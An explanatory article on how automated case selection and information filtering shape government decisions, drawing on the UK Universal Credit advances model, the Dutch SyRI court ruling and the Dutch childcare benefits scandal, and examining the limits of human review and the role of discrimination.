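# Automated case selection and information filtering as hidden decision-making

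## How the choice of cases settles outcomes before a human decides

Public bodies such as benefits departments and tax authorities receive millions of claims and returns, but their staff can closely examine only a small share. Case selection means choosing which claims, returns, people or places to investigate, audit, search or patrol. Information filtering means choosing which facts, documents or messages reach the person who decides. Agencies long relied on clerks and rules of thumb for both tasks. Many now use a selection tool, which here means any rule, score or model that does either task, from a simple checklist to machine learning.

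A human official usually still makes the formal decision to refuse a payment, assess more tax or detain a traveller, but only in the cases the tool selected. For everyone else, the tool's selection determines the outcome.

People who claim Universal Credit, the main British benefit for those of working age, can ask for an advance before their first payment arrives. The Department for Work and Pensions paid 1.4 million of these advances in 2024-25. Its transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, describes a machine-learning model that estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. An employee then approves or declines each high-risk request. The department stresses that there is "always a human intervention and decision", but in the same record it compares the waiting time for these requests with the time for requests "approved automatically". So employees decide only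 the requests that the model or some other fraud control picks out, and the rest are approved without a human decision.

### Four stages of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that a machine can take over into four stages. Information acquisition gathers and registers data, information analysis draws an estimate or inference from the data, decision selection picks a course of action, and action implementation carries it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. Older scales gave a whole system a single rating between human and machine control, so they could not show when a system was almost entirely automatic at one stage and entirely manual at another.

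At the acquisition stage, software with low automation may sort incoming items by priority or highlight some of them, but the operator can still read them all. High automation filters the items, so the operator sees only some of them. At the analysis stage, low automation projects a trend into the future, as when a cockpit display shows an aircraft's likely path. High automation merges many variables into a single value, such as the risk score a selection tool uses to rank cases by the expected chance or size of a problem.

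Highlighting and filtering can use the same score. Suppose an office receives 500 complaints and software marks 20 of them as urgent. An official with a free afternoon can read some of the other 480 and may discover that the marking is poor. If the software delivers only the 20, the official has no way to find out. The difference shrinks when time is short, because someone who can read only 20 complaints will read the marked ones, so highlighting has the same effect as filtering.

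In these terms, the advances model heavily automates acquisition and analysis but leaves decision selection manual for the requests it refers. The statement "a human makes the final decision" may accurately describe decision selection while giving a claimant no information about acquisition or analysis.

The four stages describe systems better than they predict how people behave in them. Jamieson and Skraaning, in an exchange with Kaber, agreed that models of this type may fail to describe what operators do in complex real systems, where outcomes depend on more than human information processing. This is a serious limitation for a designer deciding how much to automate, but it matters less for finding where a machine's choice enters a procedure.

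### What a reviewer can and cannot correct

Suppose an office has 100,000 claims, of which 5% are wrong. This 5% is the base rate, the share of all cases that have the problem being sought. A selection tool gives every claim a risk score, and staff check the 2,000 claims with the highest scores because that is all they have time for. The threshold is the score above which the office selects a case, and here the number of staff determines it. Suppose also that staff find a problem in 30% of the selected cases, a share called the hit rate. The table compares this result with a random draw of the same size and with a hypothetical perfect tool.

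| | Risk score, 30% hit rate | Random draw | Perfect tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims checked | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Wrong claims found | 600 | about 100 | 2,000 |
| Correct claimants examined | 1,400 | about 1,900 | 0 |
| Wrong claims never seen | 4,400 (88%) | about 4,900 (98%) | 3,000 (60%) |

The tool makes each hour of staff time six times as productive as choosing cases at random would. The office still never selects 4,400 cases that have a problem.

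Perfect reviewers clear all 1,400 correct claimants and catch all 600 errors, which leaves 4,400 errors uncorrected. Reviewers who overlook a fifth of the errors in front of them catch 480, and the uncorrected total rises to 4,520. No reviewer can bring the total below 4,400, because reviewers never see the cases that weren't selected. Human review after selection can therefore correct false alarms but cannot correct misses. To reduce the misses, the office needs more staff, a better tool or some other way of choosing files to review, such as complaints, tip-offs or random checks.

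The office would not see the 4,400 in its own results either. It can use the 2,000 outcomes it has on record to calculate the hit rate, but not the base rate or the number of misses. The example assumes the 5%, but a real agency has to measure it separately. The Department for Work and Pensions does this by statistical sampling. The sampling covered 91% of benefit spending in 2025-26, according to *Report on Accounts* (2026), an annual report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. It produced the estimate that overpayments made up 8.5% of Universal Credit spending that year, which could not have been calculated from selected cases, however many there were.

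People are reasonably good at dismissing some false alarms. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm*, tested this with software that declares two photographs to show the same person when their similarity score passes a threshold. For each of four commercial algorithms, they collected pairs of different people that the algorithm would wrongly match, in three bands of strictness. The loosest band contained pairs that would pass a threshold allowing one false match per 1,000 comparisons of different people but fail one allowing one per 10,000. For the strictest band, the limits were one in 100,000 and one in a million. Then 801 untrained volunteers each judged 12 pairs, nine false matches and three genuine.

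The volunteers caught some false matches, but fewer in the stricter bands, and their success varied with the algorithm that had produced the false match. This makes sense because a strict threshold stops most lookalikes, and those that still pass also fool people. The researchers chose the highest-scoring pairs in each band, so reviewers would probably do better on an ordinary mix. The volunteers also had not seen the algorithm's result, which real reviewers generally have. The experiment included no pairs of photographs of the same person that an algorithm had failed to match. Someone who reviews only declared matches would never see such pairs at work.

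Legislators have still relied on human review. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings that address it. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as European data protection law does. Whether selecting a case counts as such a decision is a separate legal question. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Meaningful human review usually means review by a person who understands how the tool selected the case and has the authority and time to reach a different result.

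Green finds two flaws in policies that require human oversight of automated systems. First, people are mostly bad at it. They commit errors of commission, following a system's advice when it is wrong and contrary evidence is available, and errors of omission, failing to act because the system gave no alert. London police using live face recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. Judges in several US jurisdictions do override risk assessments, but often to detain defendants whom the tool recommended for release. Second, because this oversight does not work, requiring it gives agencies a false sense of security in adopting doubtful tools and lets vendors and managers shift the blame onto front-line staff.

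Green may be somewhat too pessimistic about false alarms. The face-matching volunteers, who judged the photographs without being told the algorithm's conclusions, corrected some of its errors. Green also cites an evaluation from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which child-welfare staff overrode many of a screening algorithm's mistakes. But misses are a more serious problem than Green's critique suggests. Much of Green's evidence comes from settings such as courts, where officials see every case whether or not an algorithm scores it. Training or a lighter workload might prevent errors of omission there. When an algorithm selects the cases, however, reviewers never see the ones it misses, so even a reviewer with none of the weaknesses Green describes could not correct them.

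Green proposes "institutional oversight." Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and the justification would need public review and approval. This scrutiny would come early enough to affect which cases reach a reviewer.

### Choices made before anyone opens a file

The first choice is which population to check, since a tool can find problems only where its operators run it. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) urged the Department for Work and Pensions to extend its detection work, which had focused on Universal Credit, to other benefits. The department's focus is defensible, because Universal Credit accounted for 68% of all overpaid money in 2025-26. But Pension Credit, a benefit for older people on low incomes, had the higher overpayment rate,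 at 10% of spending. An agency that targets the largest total loss would start with a different benefit from one that targets the highest error rate, and each would miss errors that the other might have found.

Outcomes also depend on what data the tool can read. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated ways of choosing which US food-aid cases staff should recheck before payment. In one design, a statistical model ranks cases by risk. In another, a language model reads every case file and flags discrepancies, such as a wage a caseworker copied wrongly from a pay stub. It cannot flag income from a job the applicant never mentioned, because nothing in the file points to it. The simulation covered 27 jurisdictions with payment error rates of 6% or more, the level at which a new federal law makes states pay part of the benefit bill. Reviewing only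 the AI-flagged cases brought 19 of them below 6%. Reviewing those cases and then searching the unflagged ones in the ordinary way brought 26 below 6%.

These results depend on assumed rates of detection and correction, so they are weak evidence of how well a real language model would do. They are more useful for showing how much the outcome changes with the assumptions. When fewer errors were assumed to leave a trace in the file, flags alone rescued 14 jurisdictions; when more were, flags rescued all 27. The combined design rescued between 25 and 27 because it kept a way to reach cases that the AI had passed over. Tools that learn from past cases also face the problem of selective labels, which means that the data record the true outcome only for cases that someone earlier chose to examine.

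A selection tool's objective, the quantity its builders want it to find, changes what counts as success. Between August 2022 and March 2025, British officials reviewed 1.15 million Universal Credit claims in a programme called Targeted Case Review. The National Audit Office gives its hit rate for 2024-25 as 20%. A random sample of claims, drawn for the annual fraud and error statistics, had a higher hit rate of 24%. The department said the two exercises have different aims. Targeted Case Review is meant to find errors of higher value, whereas the random sample counts a payment as incorrect if it is wrong by 10 pence or more.

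That answer is plausible because a tool with a lower hit rate can recover more money. A tool that finds 400 errors averaging £5,000 recovers £2 million, while one that finds 600 errors averaging £500 has a better hit rate but recovers only £300,000. Hit rates are comparable only when the objective and the definition of an error are the same. The US food-aid statistics ignored errors of up to $56 in 2024, so even the base rate depends partly on the threshold officials set. The objective also determines which kinds of error a tool looks for. A tool that searches for fraud does not look for people who receive less than they are entitled to. In 2025-26 official mistakes led to an estimated £1.2 billion in underpaid British benefits, and claimants' own errors left another £3.7 billion unclaimed, according to the National Audit Office.

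Budgets commonly set the threshold, and a larger budget can lower the hit rate even as the office finds more errors. Suppose the office with 100,000 claims hires enough staff to check 4,000 of them instead of 2,000. The additional 2,000 claims have lower scores, so assume that 15% of them are wrong. The office finds 300 more errors and its misses fall to 4,100, but its hit rate drops from 30% to 22.5%. Managers judged only on the hit rate would have a reason to raise the threshold and check fewer claims, which would improve the rate but leave more errors undetected.

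The last choice is what to tell the reviewer. In the British advances system, the employee sees no risk rating and does not learn that the model made the referral. The department also mixes in randomly chosen requests, so a referral alone proves nothing. This is a sensible way to keep employees from deferring to the model, but it fits poorly with the idea of meaningful human review, because an employee who does not know that a model selected the case can hardly ask whether the selection was justified.

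Chohlas-Wood's design instead shows the reviewer the exact discrepancy. The simulation assumes that checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, compared with ten minutes and 50% for an ordinary check of one part of a file. Much of the savings comes from this difference. But in the combined design, reviewers check only the flags in a flagged case, so the flags filter out any other errors in the file. This is one reason the District of Columbia remained above the limit. It needed to eliminate about 57% of its error dollars and eliminated 55%.

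### The case for selection as the allocation of staff time

The Department for Work and Pensions' fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), sets out a practical defence for agencies that use selection tools. The department argues that it cannot ignore fraud, and that demanding evidence from every applicant before paying an advance would be inefficient and would burden honest applicants. The model directs staff to the riskiest requests and is about three times as effective at finding fraud risk as a random control group. A person reviews the evidence before any referred request is refused, and applicants can appeal. For referred requests that staff approve, the median extra delay is one day. On this view, selection allocates scarce staff time, and nobody is harmed until a person acts.

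Much of this is right. Any method of choosing 2,000 claims out of 100,000 leaves 98,000 unexamined, and in the worked example a random draw would have selected 500 more correct claims and found 500 fewer errors. When the undetected problem is a wrongly paid advance, missing it costs public money, and the department estimated total fraud and error on advances in 2024-25 at between £0 and £60 million. Few people would want every applicant questioned to recover the remainder.

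Automated case selection can harm people before a person acts. In Allegheny County, the algorithm informs decisions about which families child-welfare workers investigate. If a child in danger scores below the threshold, the harm is that nobody acts. With Universal Credit advances, the harm is milder and falls on the people selected, who asked for money early because they needed it and then wait longer. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reported that staff had rejected around 7,000 high-risk requests over three years, saving less than £5 million. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, said the small return raised questions about whether the tool was proportionate. A department spokesperson replied that "real people always make the final call".

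The staff who reviewed referrals could not have corrected the disparities that the fairness assessment found. The model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals, yet staff were no more likely to reject their requests after referral. It also referred claimants aged 45 and over more often than those aged 35 to 44, although referrals of the older claimants were correct less often. An employee who approved one of these requests ended the delay for that claimant only, and analysts found the pattern only by comparing referral rates across all applicants. The department said it would retrain the model.

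## SyRI, the Dutch welfare-fraud system stopped by a court

The British advances model scores people who have just asked for money. The Dutch government went further with Systeem Risico Indicatie ("system risk indication"), or SyRI. This selection tool linked records that public bodies already held to search for fraud among people in particular neighbourhoods, whether or not they had recently applied for anything. The Hague District Court ruled on 5 February 2020, in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, that the rules governing SyRI violated the right to private life. The judgment describes the procedure in detail, although the government kept the risk model secret even from the judges.

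### From a request to a risk report

Dutch agencies were linking records to find benefit fraud well before SyRI. In a 2005 project called Waterproof, they compared water consumption with the registered living arrangements of social assistance recipients in 65 municipalities. Parliament gave SyRI its own legal basis from January 2014.

Only the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment could run SyRI, at the request of two or more public bodies working together. Municipalities, the employee insurance agency, the Social Insurance Bank, the tax administration, the immigration service and the ministry's own inspectorate could take part. Their request had to state the project's aim, the records each body would supply, and the risk model and indicators they wanted to use. An indicator was any information that made a particular circumstance plausible.

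SyRI could use seventeen categories of data: work, taxes, sanctions, property, housing, debts, pensions, education funding, benefits, grounds for exclusion from benefits, permits, past compliance with the law, health insurance status, identifying details, trade data on companies, and duties to take civic integration courses or return to work. The list was closed, but the court found it hard to imagine any personal data that would fall outside it.

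The Benefits Intelligence Agency, a foundation that handles data exchange for municipalities, combined the files. It replaced names, citizen service numbers and addresses with codes and stored the key in a separate file. Software then compared the coded records with the risk model. Each matching indicator added points, and rarer indicators added more. Anyone whose total reached a preset threshold became a "potential hit".

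The government published only a few examples of possible indicators: two benefit recipients registered at different addresses but living together, a bank balance that had grown exponentially within a year, and a person with several lock-up garages who had registered multiple vehicles in a short time.

The agency decoded the hits and sent them to an analysis unit at the inspectorate. Van Ark (2018), the state secretary responsible for SyRI, explained in answers to parliamentary questions (*Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*) that officials checked whether the discrepancies had an innocent explanation. If they found none, the minister sent the participating bodies a risk report, which named a person or company as worth investigating and included the data behind that finding. The police and prosecutors could not request a SyRI project, but they could ask for its risk reports.

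The state described the analysis unit's work as a human check for both false positives and false negatives. But the unit received only the records that had reached the threshold, so it could not correct the false negatives.

The ministry could keep a risk report in a register for up to two years. It had four weeks after the analysis was finished to destroy the data on people the analysts had cleared. Nobody had to tell a person that a report about them existed. The ministry announced each project in the Government Gazette, and people could ask whether they were in the register, but they first had to suspect that they were.

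### What the projects found

*Brief van de Minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2015), the minister's letter to the Tweede Kamer (the lower house of parliament), gives the results of 21 projects that used SyRI's forerunners between 2008 and 2014. Nineteen of them targeted neighbourhoods. Together the projects produced about €22 million: €12.3 million in tax assessments and fines, €4.8 million from benefit fraud, €3.4 million in corrected allowances and €1.5 million in fines for breaches of employment law. The results varied widely. One Utrecht project accounted for about €3 million, while a project in Almelo had no financial results.

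These sums are weak evidence that the selection tool worked. The minister gave no hit rate and no comparison with teams that searched similar streets without the tool. More than half the money came from taxes, so the total is also a poor measure of how well the method found benefit fraud.

Officials launched five projects under the new legislation: two in Rotterdam and one each in Eindhoven, Haarlem and Capelle aan den IJssel, a town near Rotterdam. According to a widely repeated figure, investigators in Capelle found no violation in 62 of 113 files. Van Ark confirmed the numbers but said the files had not come from SyRI; the participating agencies had selected them by exchanging data under a separate provision. SyRI itself had generated 137 risk reports on individuals, which led to a list of 41 addresses for the project team. By the time Van Ark gave this account, officials had destroyed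 the project data, as the rules required, and could no longer reconstruct the whole procedure.

A year later, Van Ark (2019) said in further answers that SyRI's reports had played no part in the Capelle investigations because some data fields had been filled in incorrectly. Kathalijne Buitenweg, the member of parliament who had asked the questions, pointed to a different explanation in the project report, which was that most of the signals contained information that the agencies already had or that was out of date. In a third set of answers, Van Ark (2020) admitted that officials had mixed up a draft of the report with the final version. Only the draft stated that SyRI had led to no investigations. The statement was true as far as Van Ark could establish, but the ministry could not trace why it had been removed.

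Rotterdam abandoned a trial of SyRI in the summer of 2019, according to DutchNews.nl's *UN rapporteur criticises Dutch system to identify social security fraud* (2019). The newspaper de Volkskrant found that SyRI had not detected any fraud, as Privacy-Web reported in *SyRI algoritme dat burgers aanmerkt als hoog frauderisico*.

### The test under Article 8

A coalition of civil society groups, led by the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, had sued the state, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. They argued mainly from Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, home and correspondence. A government may interfere with this right only if the interference has a basis in law, serves a legitimate aim and is "necessary in a democratic society". To be necessary, it must meet a pressing social need and be proportionate,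 and there must be no less intrusive way to achieve the same aim.

The Hague District Court agreed with the state that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the need was pressing, citing uncontested estimates of €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. The claimants objected that SyRI's projects had achieved nothing, but the court said the state did not have to prove a tool's effectiveness in advance to show a pressing need. The court did not decide whether the law was clear enough to count as a proper legal basis, because it found the legislation disproportionate in any case.

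The state argued that SyRI only compared existing facts using a "simple decision tree" and that people then investigated the discrepancies. Van Ark had told parliament in 2018 that a risk report was only a reason to look further. She said it was not evidence of a violation and could never be sufficient grounds for a penalty, and that anyone later penalised could appeal.

The court agreed that a risk report was not intended to have legal effect, but held that it significantly affected the private life of the person it named, even if no investigation or sanction followed. Officials could keep and use the report for two years, and the police and prosecutors could obtain it, all without the person's knowledge. On this reasoning, the reports on 137 people in Capelle affected their private lives even though no agency acted on the reports.

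This answer matters beyond SyRI because it treats being selected as an interference in itself. But the court relied heavily on the storage and sharing of the reports, so a tool that picked a file for a routine check and kept no record of the selection would be a harder case.

### Why secrecy was decisive

The state refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators because people could then adjust their behaviour to avoid detection, which is a real concern for any agency that looks for fraud. But the refusal meant the state could not support its own description of SyRI in court. The judges could not confirm that the tool was a simple decision tree, see how the inspectorate had validated the model or check why an indicator pointed to fraud. They accepted for the purposes of the case that SyRI did not then use deep learning or data mining, but noted that the legislation allowed both.

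The secrecy also made it hard for people named in a risk report to contest it, because they did not know what had produced the score. People who had not been flagged could not tell whether the agencies had been right to link and use their data. The analysis unit's human check did not solve these problems, because the unit's method of making the final selection was also secret.

The court's second objection was that nobody independent checked whether a project needed so much data or weighed the intrusion caused by combining it. Each participating body assessed only its own files. A national steering group advised the minister, but its members came from organisations with an interest in catching fraud. The inspectorate sat on that group, could take part in projects and analysed the hits. The state had also not carried out a privacy assessment for each project, although there had been only five.

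The court said that using risk profiles was not in itself contrary to Article 8. The state had cited earlier rulings that allowed agencies to link files in order to choose cases for inspection, but the court found those cases different because they involved limited data and profiles justified by objective criteria. It declined to order the state to publish its models, but it required insight into the model or, failing that, other legal safeguards to make up for the secrecy. A confidential review by an independent body might therefore have helped save SyRI, though the judges did not specify what would have been enough.

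### What the court left undecided

Both sides accepted that SyRI involved profiling, the automated use of personal data to assess or predict something about a person. The claimants argued that a risk report was also an automated decision prohibited by Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The court did not rule on this because it could decide the case under Article 8 of the Convention.

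The court also did not find that SyRI discriminated. In a brief quoted by the American Society of International Law (ASIL), Philip Alston, then the UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, had warned of "significant potential threats to human rights", above all for the poorest. DutchNews.nl reported that Alston thought the system appeared to discriminate against poor people and those from minority backgrounds. The claimants added that searching only areas already known for problems would turn up more irregularities there and so confirm the areas' reputation.

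At the hearing the state confirmed that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts". The court held that this was not necessarily disproportionate, but it saw a risk that the tool would make biased links based on low income or an immigration background. The court could not determine whether the safeguards were adequate because it had no access to the indicators. The claimants' point is also a case of selective labels, because the inspectorate could adjust the model using investigators' feedback, which covered only the neighbourhoods that officials had chosen to search.

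### Data sharing after the judgment

The government did not appeal, partly because SyRI had not proved its worth. In *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2020), Van Ark told the Tweede Kamer that no SyRI projects were running and that the ministry would reject any new request. Van Ark wanted to develop a new instrument with better safeguards, and said that the agencies' joint intervention teams would continue.

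The judgment allowed this because the court had struck down the provisions on SyRI but not the more general one under which agencies exchange data to combat fraud, which was also the basis for Capelle's 113 files. The city of Venlo ran another neighbourhood project from January 2021 to July 2022 (Gemeente Venlo, *Eindrapport Wijkgerichte Aanpak Venlo*, 2023).

The ministry later commissioned the research firm Pro Facto to review the partnership. The firm's report, *Privacy en non-discriminatie bij samenwerking in de Landelijke Stuurgroep Interventieteams* (2024), found that the agencies paid considerable attention to privacy but could not see how their partners selected the personal data they shared. The agencies had also recorded too few measures against discrimination, particularly indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral criterion disadvantages one group. Two of the court's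 concerns about SyRI still applied to the partnership, which continued after SyRI ended.

Parliament meanwhile considered a broader law on data-sharing partnerships, known by its Dutch initials WGS. *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights* (Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken, 2021) called the proposal arguably more invasive than the SyRI legislation. Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, reported that the FNV and a national council representing benefit recipients feared a repeat of the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration wrongly treated parents as fraudsters. It also reported that the data protection authority opposed several drafts. Legislators amended the bill before the Senate passed it in June 2024.

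The law took effect on 1 March 2025. It covers four existing partnerships, which deal with complex cases (such as domestic violence and youth crime), organised crime, the integrity of the financial sector, and hidden criminal or untaxed assets (Government of the Netherlands, *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act*, 2024). The partnership that used SyRI is not among them, but the law still allows agencies to share data under other legislation. Under a companion act, the minister may provide for data processing by new partnerships only in urgent situations, according to the government gazette (Staatscourant, 2023).

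In some respects, *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024) goes further than the SyRI rules did. It allows private parties to join a partnership and lets partnerships keep personal data for up to five years. Participants must supply the designated data that the partnership needs unless they have weighty reasons to refuse.

The safeguards are also stronger. A partnership that analyses data automatically must explain its indicators or other underlying logic to the public, and may use only algorithms whose results can be traced and checked. These rules address the secrecy that led the court to stop SyRI. They do less to meet the court's demand for independent review, because the participants appoint the committee that advises on whether their data processing is lawful.

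A person must also check that each automated result was produced carefully before the partnership passes it on.

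## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

While one Dutch ministry ran SyRI, the tax administration used a different selection tool to check applications for childcare benefit. The benefit covers part of the cost of registered childcare, from a third for high earners to 96% for low-income families. About 583,000 households receive it. Toeslagen, the tax administration's benefits department, pays it in advance and sets the final amount after the year ends, so parents who received too much must repay the excess.

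During the 2010s, Toeslagen wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded repayments that many could not afford. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. Accounts of the scandal often treat four separate things as one: a model that scored applications, manual investigations of suspected organised fraud, a blacklist called FSV, and the practice of reclaiming a family's whole allowance over a small error.

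### How the model chose applications

*De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), contains the most detailed description of the risk classification model. The authority's investigators visited Toeslagen twice, questioned managers and staff, inspected the computer systems and obtained eight of the model's scorecards.

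Toeslagen began using the model in 2013. Staff trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications and kept adding new ones. The more an application resembled the incorrect examples, the higher its risk score. Training produced a scorecard that assigned points for a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare centre. The points added up to a score between 0 and 1, and an application had to score on several indicators to come near the top. The model was "self-learning" in that the training examples, rather than an official, determined how many points each indicator was worth.

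One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Applicants without it got a higher score, whatever their nationality. The model counted a Dutch citizen with a second passport as Dutch, so the common claim that it penalised dual nationals is wrong. Toeslagen did, however, store second nationalities and use them in fraud investigations. The tax administration said the indicator dated from 2013. Surviving documents show it from March 2016 until October 2018, when Toeslagen removed it because it no longer helped to predict errors.

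The nationality indicator was a poor guide to who was entitled to the benefit. A French parent registered with a Dutch municipality qualifies on the same terms as a Dutch parent, as does a parent from outside the EU with a valid residence permit. The data protection authority pointed out that Toeslagen could have combined nationality with registration and residence status in one indicator, which would have predicted entitlement more accurately. Because this less intrusive option existed, the authority found the use of nationality unnecessary and discriminatory.

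The training examples could also have introduced bias. If most of the incorrect ones came from files that officials had earlier chosen to check, the model learned partly from those officials' suspicions, a problem known as selective labels. This would be hard to establish now. The finance ministry told parliament that it could not guarantee a complete account of the model, because staff had never put most of the documents in central archives (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021).

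Toeslagen's computer system calculated each allowance and prepared a draft decision. Once a month it turned the drafts into formal decisions automatically, except for a few that it held back for checking. The model scored all of that month's applications, and officials received the 100 with the highest scores. Toeslagen also said that officials in principle checked every application that scored above 0.8 and then added the highest-scoring ones below that threshold.

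The officials could not see which indicators had produced a score, and according to the tax administration, the official handling a file "does not know why the system selects a case". The official knew that the system had selected the file as risky, but could not judge whether there was a good reason. British staff who review Universal Credit advances do not know whether a file was selected as risky, because some of their files are chosen at random.

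During the check, Toeslagen could hold back the new payment and ask the parent for evidence. If the official approved the application, the parent received the arrears with the first payment. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) makes the stronger claim that selection immediately led to suspended payments. Parents whose payments were held still had childcare bills to pay while they waited. The director of Toeslagen told investigators that the model was meant to catch errors before money was paid out, so that parents would not face large repayments later.

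### Manual investigations of organised fraud

A criminal group had brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. The case, known as the "Bulgarian fraud", increased political pressure on Toeslagen to find organised fraud. In 2013 the tax administration set up the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF) to look for people who arranged false claims for others. The team often investigated childcare agencies.

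A CAF investigation started with a tip, for example from the police or a municipal health service, about problems such as childminders' false timesheets or too many children in one home. Staff then pulled records on all the parents connected with the tip and summarised them in a "quick scan". Colleagues discussed the scan at a fortnightly meeting and, because there was no fixed policy, decided what to do next mainly from their own experience. They occasionally also looked up the parents' risk scores, but the tax administration said it never used the model to choose CAF cases.

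Nationality played a larger part here than in the model. Staff included it in their queries because they thought a group of parents with the same background might indicate organised abuse. Between 25 May 2018 and 14 February 2019 they ran 213 queries, all of which returned the applicants' nationalities. The data protection authority found no evidence that this information had ever helped a fraud investigation.

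In January 2014 officials learned that between 120 and 150 people had filed tax returns from one internet address, nearly all with false deductions for charitable gifts. The address belonged to a Ghanaian organisation in Amsterdam. In response, Toeslagen requested data on everyone with Ghanaian nationality who had recently applied for a benefit, including 6,047 applicants for childcare benefit. In its own quick scan, it concluded that any abuse was more likely to be linked to a location than to a nationality. A month later, after two citizen numbers from an old fraud case became active again, Toeslagen requested data on all 363 Bulgarian applicants from the preceding seven months. It considered 246 of them risky and decided to summon them to a tax office counter.

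In these cases people widened the selection without using a risk score. Suspicion of an agency could also extend to every family that used it. The National Ombudsman reported in 2017 on 232 families whose benefit Toeslagen had stopped after investigating their childminding agency, and called the treatment disproportionately harsh.

### The FSV blacklist and the two fines

The Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV, or "fraud signalling facility") was a database in which staff across the tax administration recorded suspicions of fraud. It held data on about 270,000 people when the administration shut it down in February 2020. These people did not know they were listed. Staff often failed to correct an entry when a suspicion proved unfounded, and an entry could lead an official to refuse someone a repayment plan.

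The model ranked new applications once a month, while FSV stored suspicions that could influence decisions years later. FSV was partly an information filter, because an official who looked up a name would see that a colleague had once suspected fraud but might not see that nothing had come of it.

The data protection authority fined the tax administration twice. The first fine, of €2.75 million in late 2021, was for storing Dutch citizens' second nationalities after 2014 and for using nationality in the model and in searches for organised fraud. Pinsent Masons' *Dutch tax authority handed record fine for discriminatory data processing* notes that the regulator set aside its usual limit of €1 million per violation because the misconduct was so serious. The second fine, of €3.7 million in April 2022, was for the FSV list. The regulator found that the administration had no legal basis for the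 list, had kept inaccurate and outdated information on it and had secured it badly.

In both cases the money went from one part of the state to another because, as a lawyer at Pinsent Masons pointed out, a fine on a government body flows back into the budget that funds it. The investigations achieved more by revealing facts that the tax administration had denied. In July 2017 it told the regulator that it held no data on second nationalities and did not use nationality to select childcare benefit applicants for checks. Its director conceded in April 2019 that this had not been accurate or complete. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* quotes Aleid Wolfsen, the regulator's chairman, as saying, "We were misled several times." The state secretary responsible, Alexandra van Huffelen, apologised for the discrimination.

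### How a small error became a large debt

Most of the financial damage occurred after selection. Officials reclaimed the whole allowance if a signature was missing from the childcare contract, or if the parent had paid the required personal contribution late or not in full. They treated this all-or-nothing approach as legally required, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court for benefit cases, upheld it until October 2019.

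A low-income family with childcare costs of €12,000 a year would receive €11,520 at the 96% rate and have to pay the remaining €480 itself. If it paid only €380, a proportionate correction would take back a small part of the allowance, but under the all-or-nothing approach it would owe the full €11,520. The poorest families ended up with the largest debts because they had received the largest allowances. A high-earning family with the same costs would have received about €4,000, so it would have owed only about a third as much for the same mistake.

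Suspending the allowance could itself cause the error that officials were looking for. Parents who relied on it to pay the childcare centre might fall behind when it stopped, and failing to pay their full contribution was grounds for reclaiming everything they had already received.

A second rule made the debts harder to repay. Debtors whom the tax administration labelled as having acted with "deliberate intent or gross negligence" lost the right to pay in instalments. Drawing on a parliamentary inquiry, Amnesty International reports that officials applied this label automatically, without examining what the parent had intended, to parents whom they had marked as fraudsters and who owed more than €3,000. They used this limit to get through thousands of requests for repayment plans faster. Both families in the example would be over the limit.

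The tax administration also had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself. Although the model was meant to find incorrect applications, this requirement gave managers a reason to recover as much money as possible, whether or not the accusations were correct.

Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer, and they could not supply a missing document without being told which one it was. Many lost jobs or homes, and some families broke up under the strain.

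### Selection rates by origin

The data protection authority had examined how the model used nationality, but not how often officials checked people of different origins. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which had received dozens of complaints of discrimination, took up that question in a preliminary study, *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten* (2022). The Institute analysed all applications for childcare benefit in 2014 and 2018 and compared parents of Dutch and foreign descent at several stages. NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* gives the main results:

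| Stage | Parents of foreign descent compared with parents of Dutch descent |
|---|---|
| Any supervisory action, on average | up to 2 times more likely |
| Selection by the model for a check, 2014 | 8 times more likely |
| "Intent or gross negligence" label, 2014 | 7 times more likely |
| "Intent or gross negligence" label, 2018 | 5 times more likely |

The study covered every application in those years, so sampling error cannot explain the differences. The gap was much wider for the model than for supervision as a whole, which suggests that the model selected less evenly than Toeslagen's other methods.

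We cannot tell from the figures how much of the gap came from the nationality indicator. The model treated a Dutch citizen whose parents were born in Morocco as Dutch, while the Institute counted the same person as being of foreign descent. If many such citizens were selected, other indicators must have contributed to the gap. These simple ratios also do not show whether error rates in applications differed between the groups. But a difference in error rates would not justify the label, which officials assigned without examining what a parent had intended.

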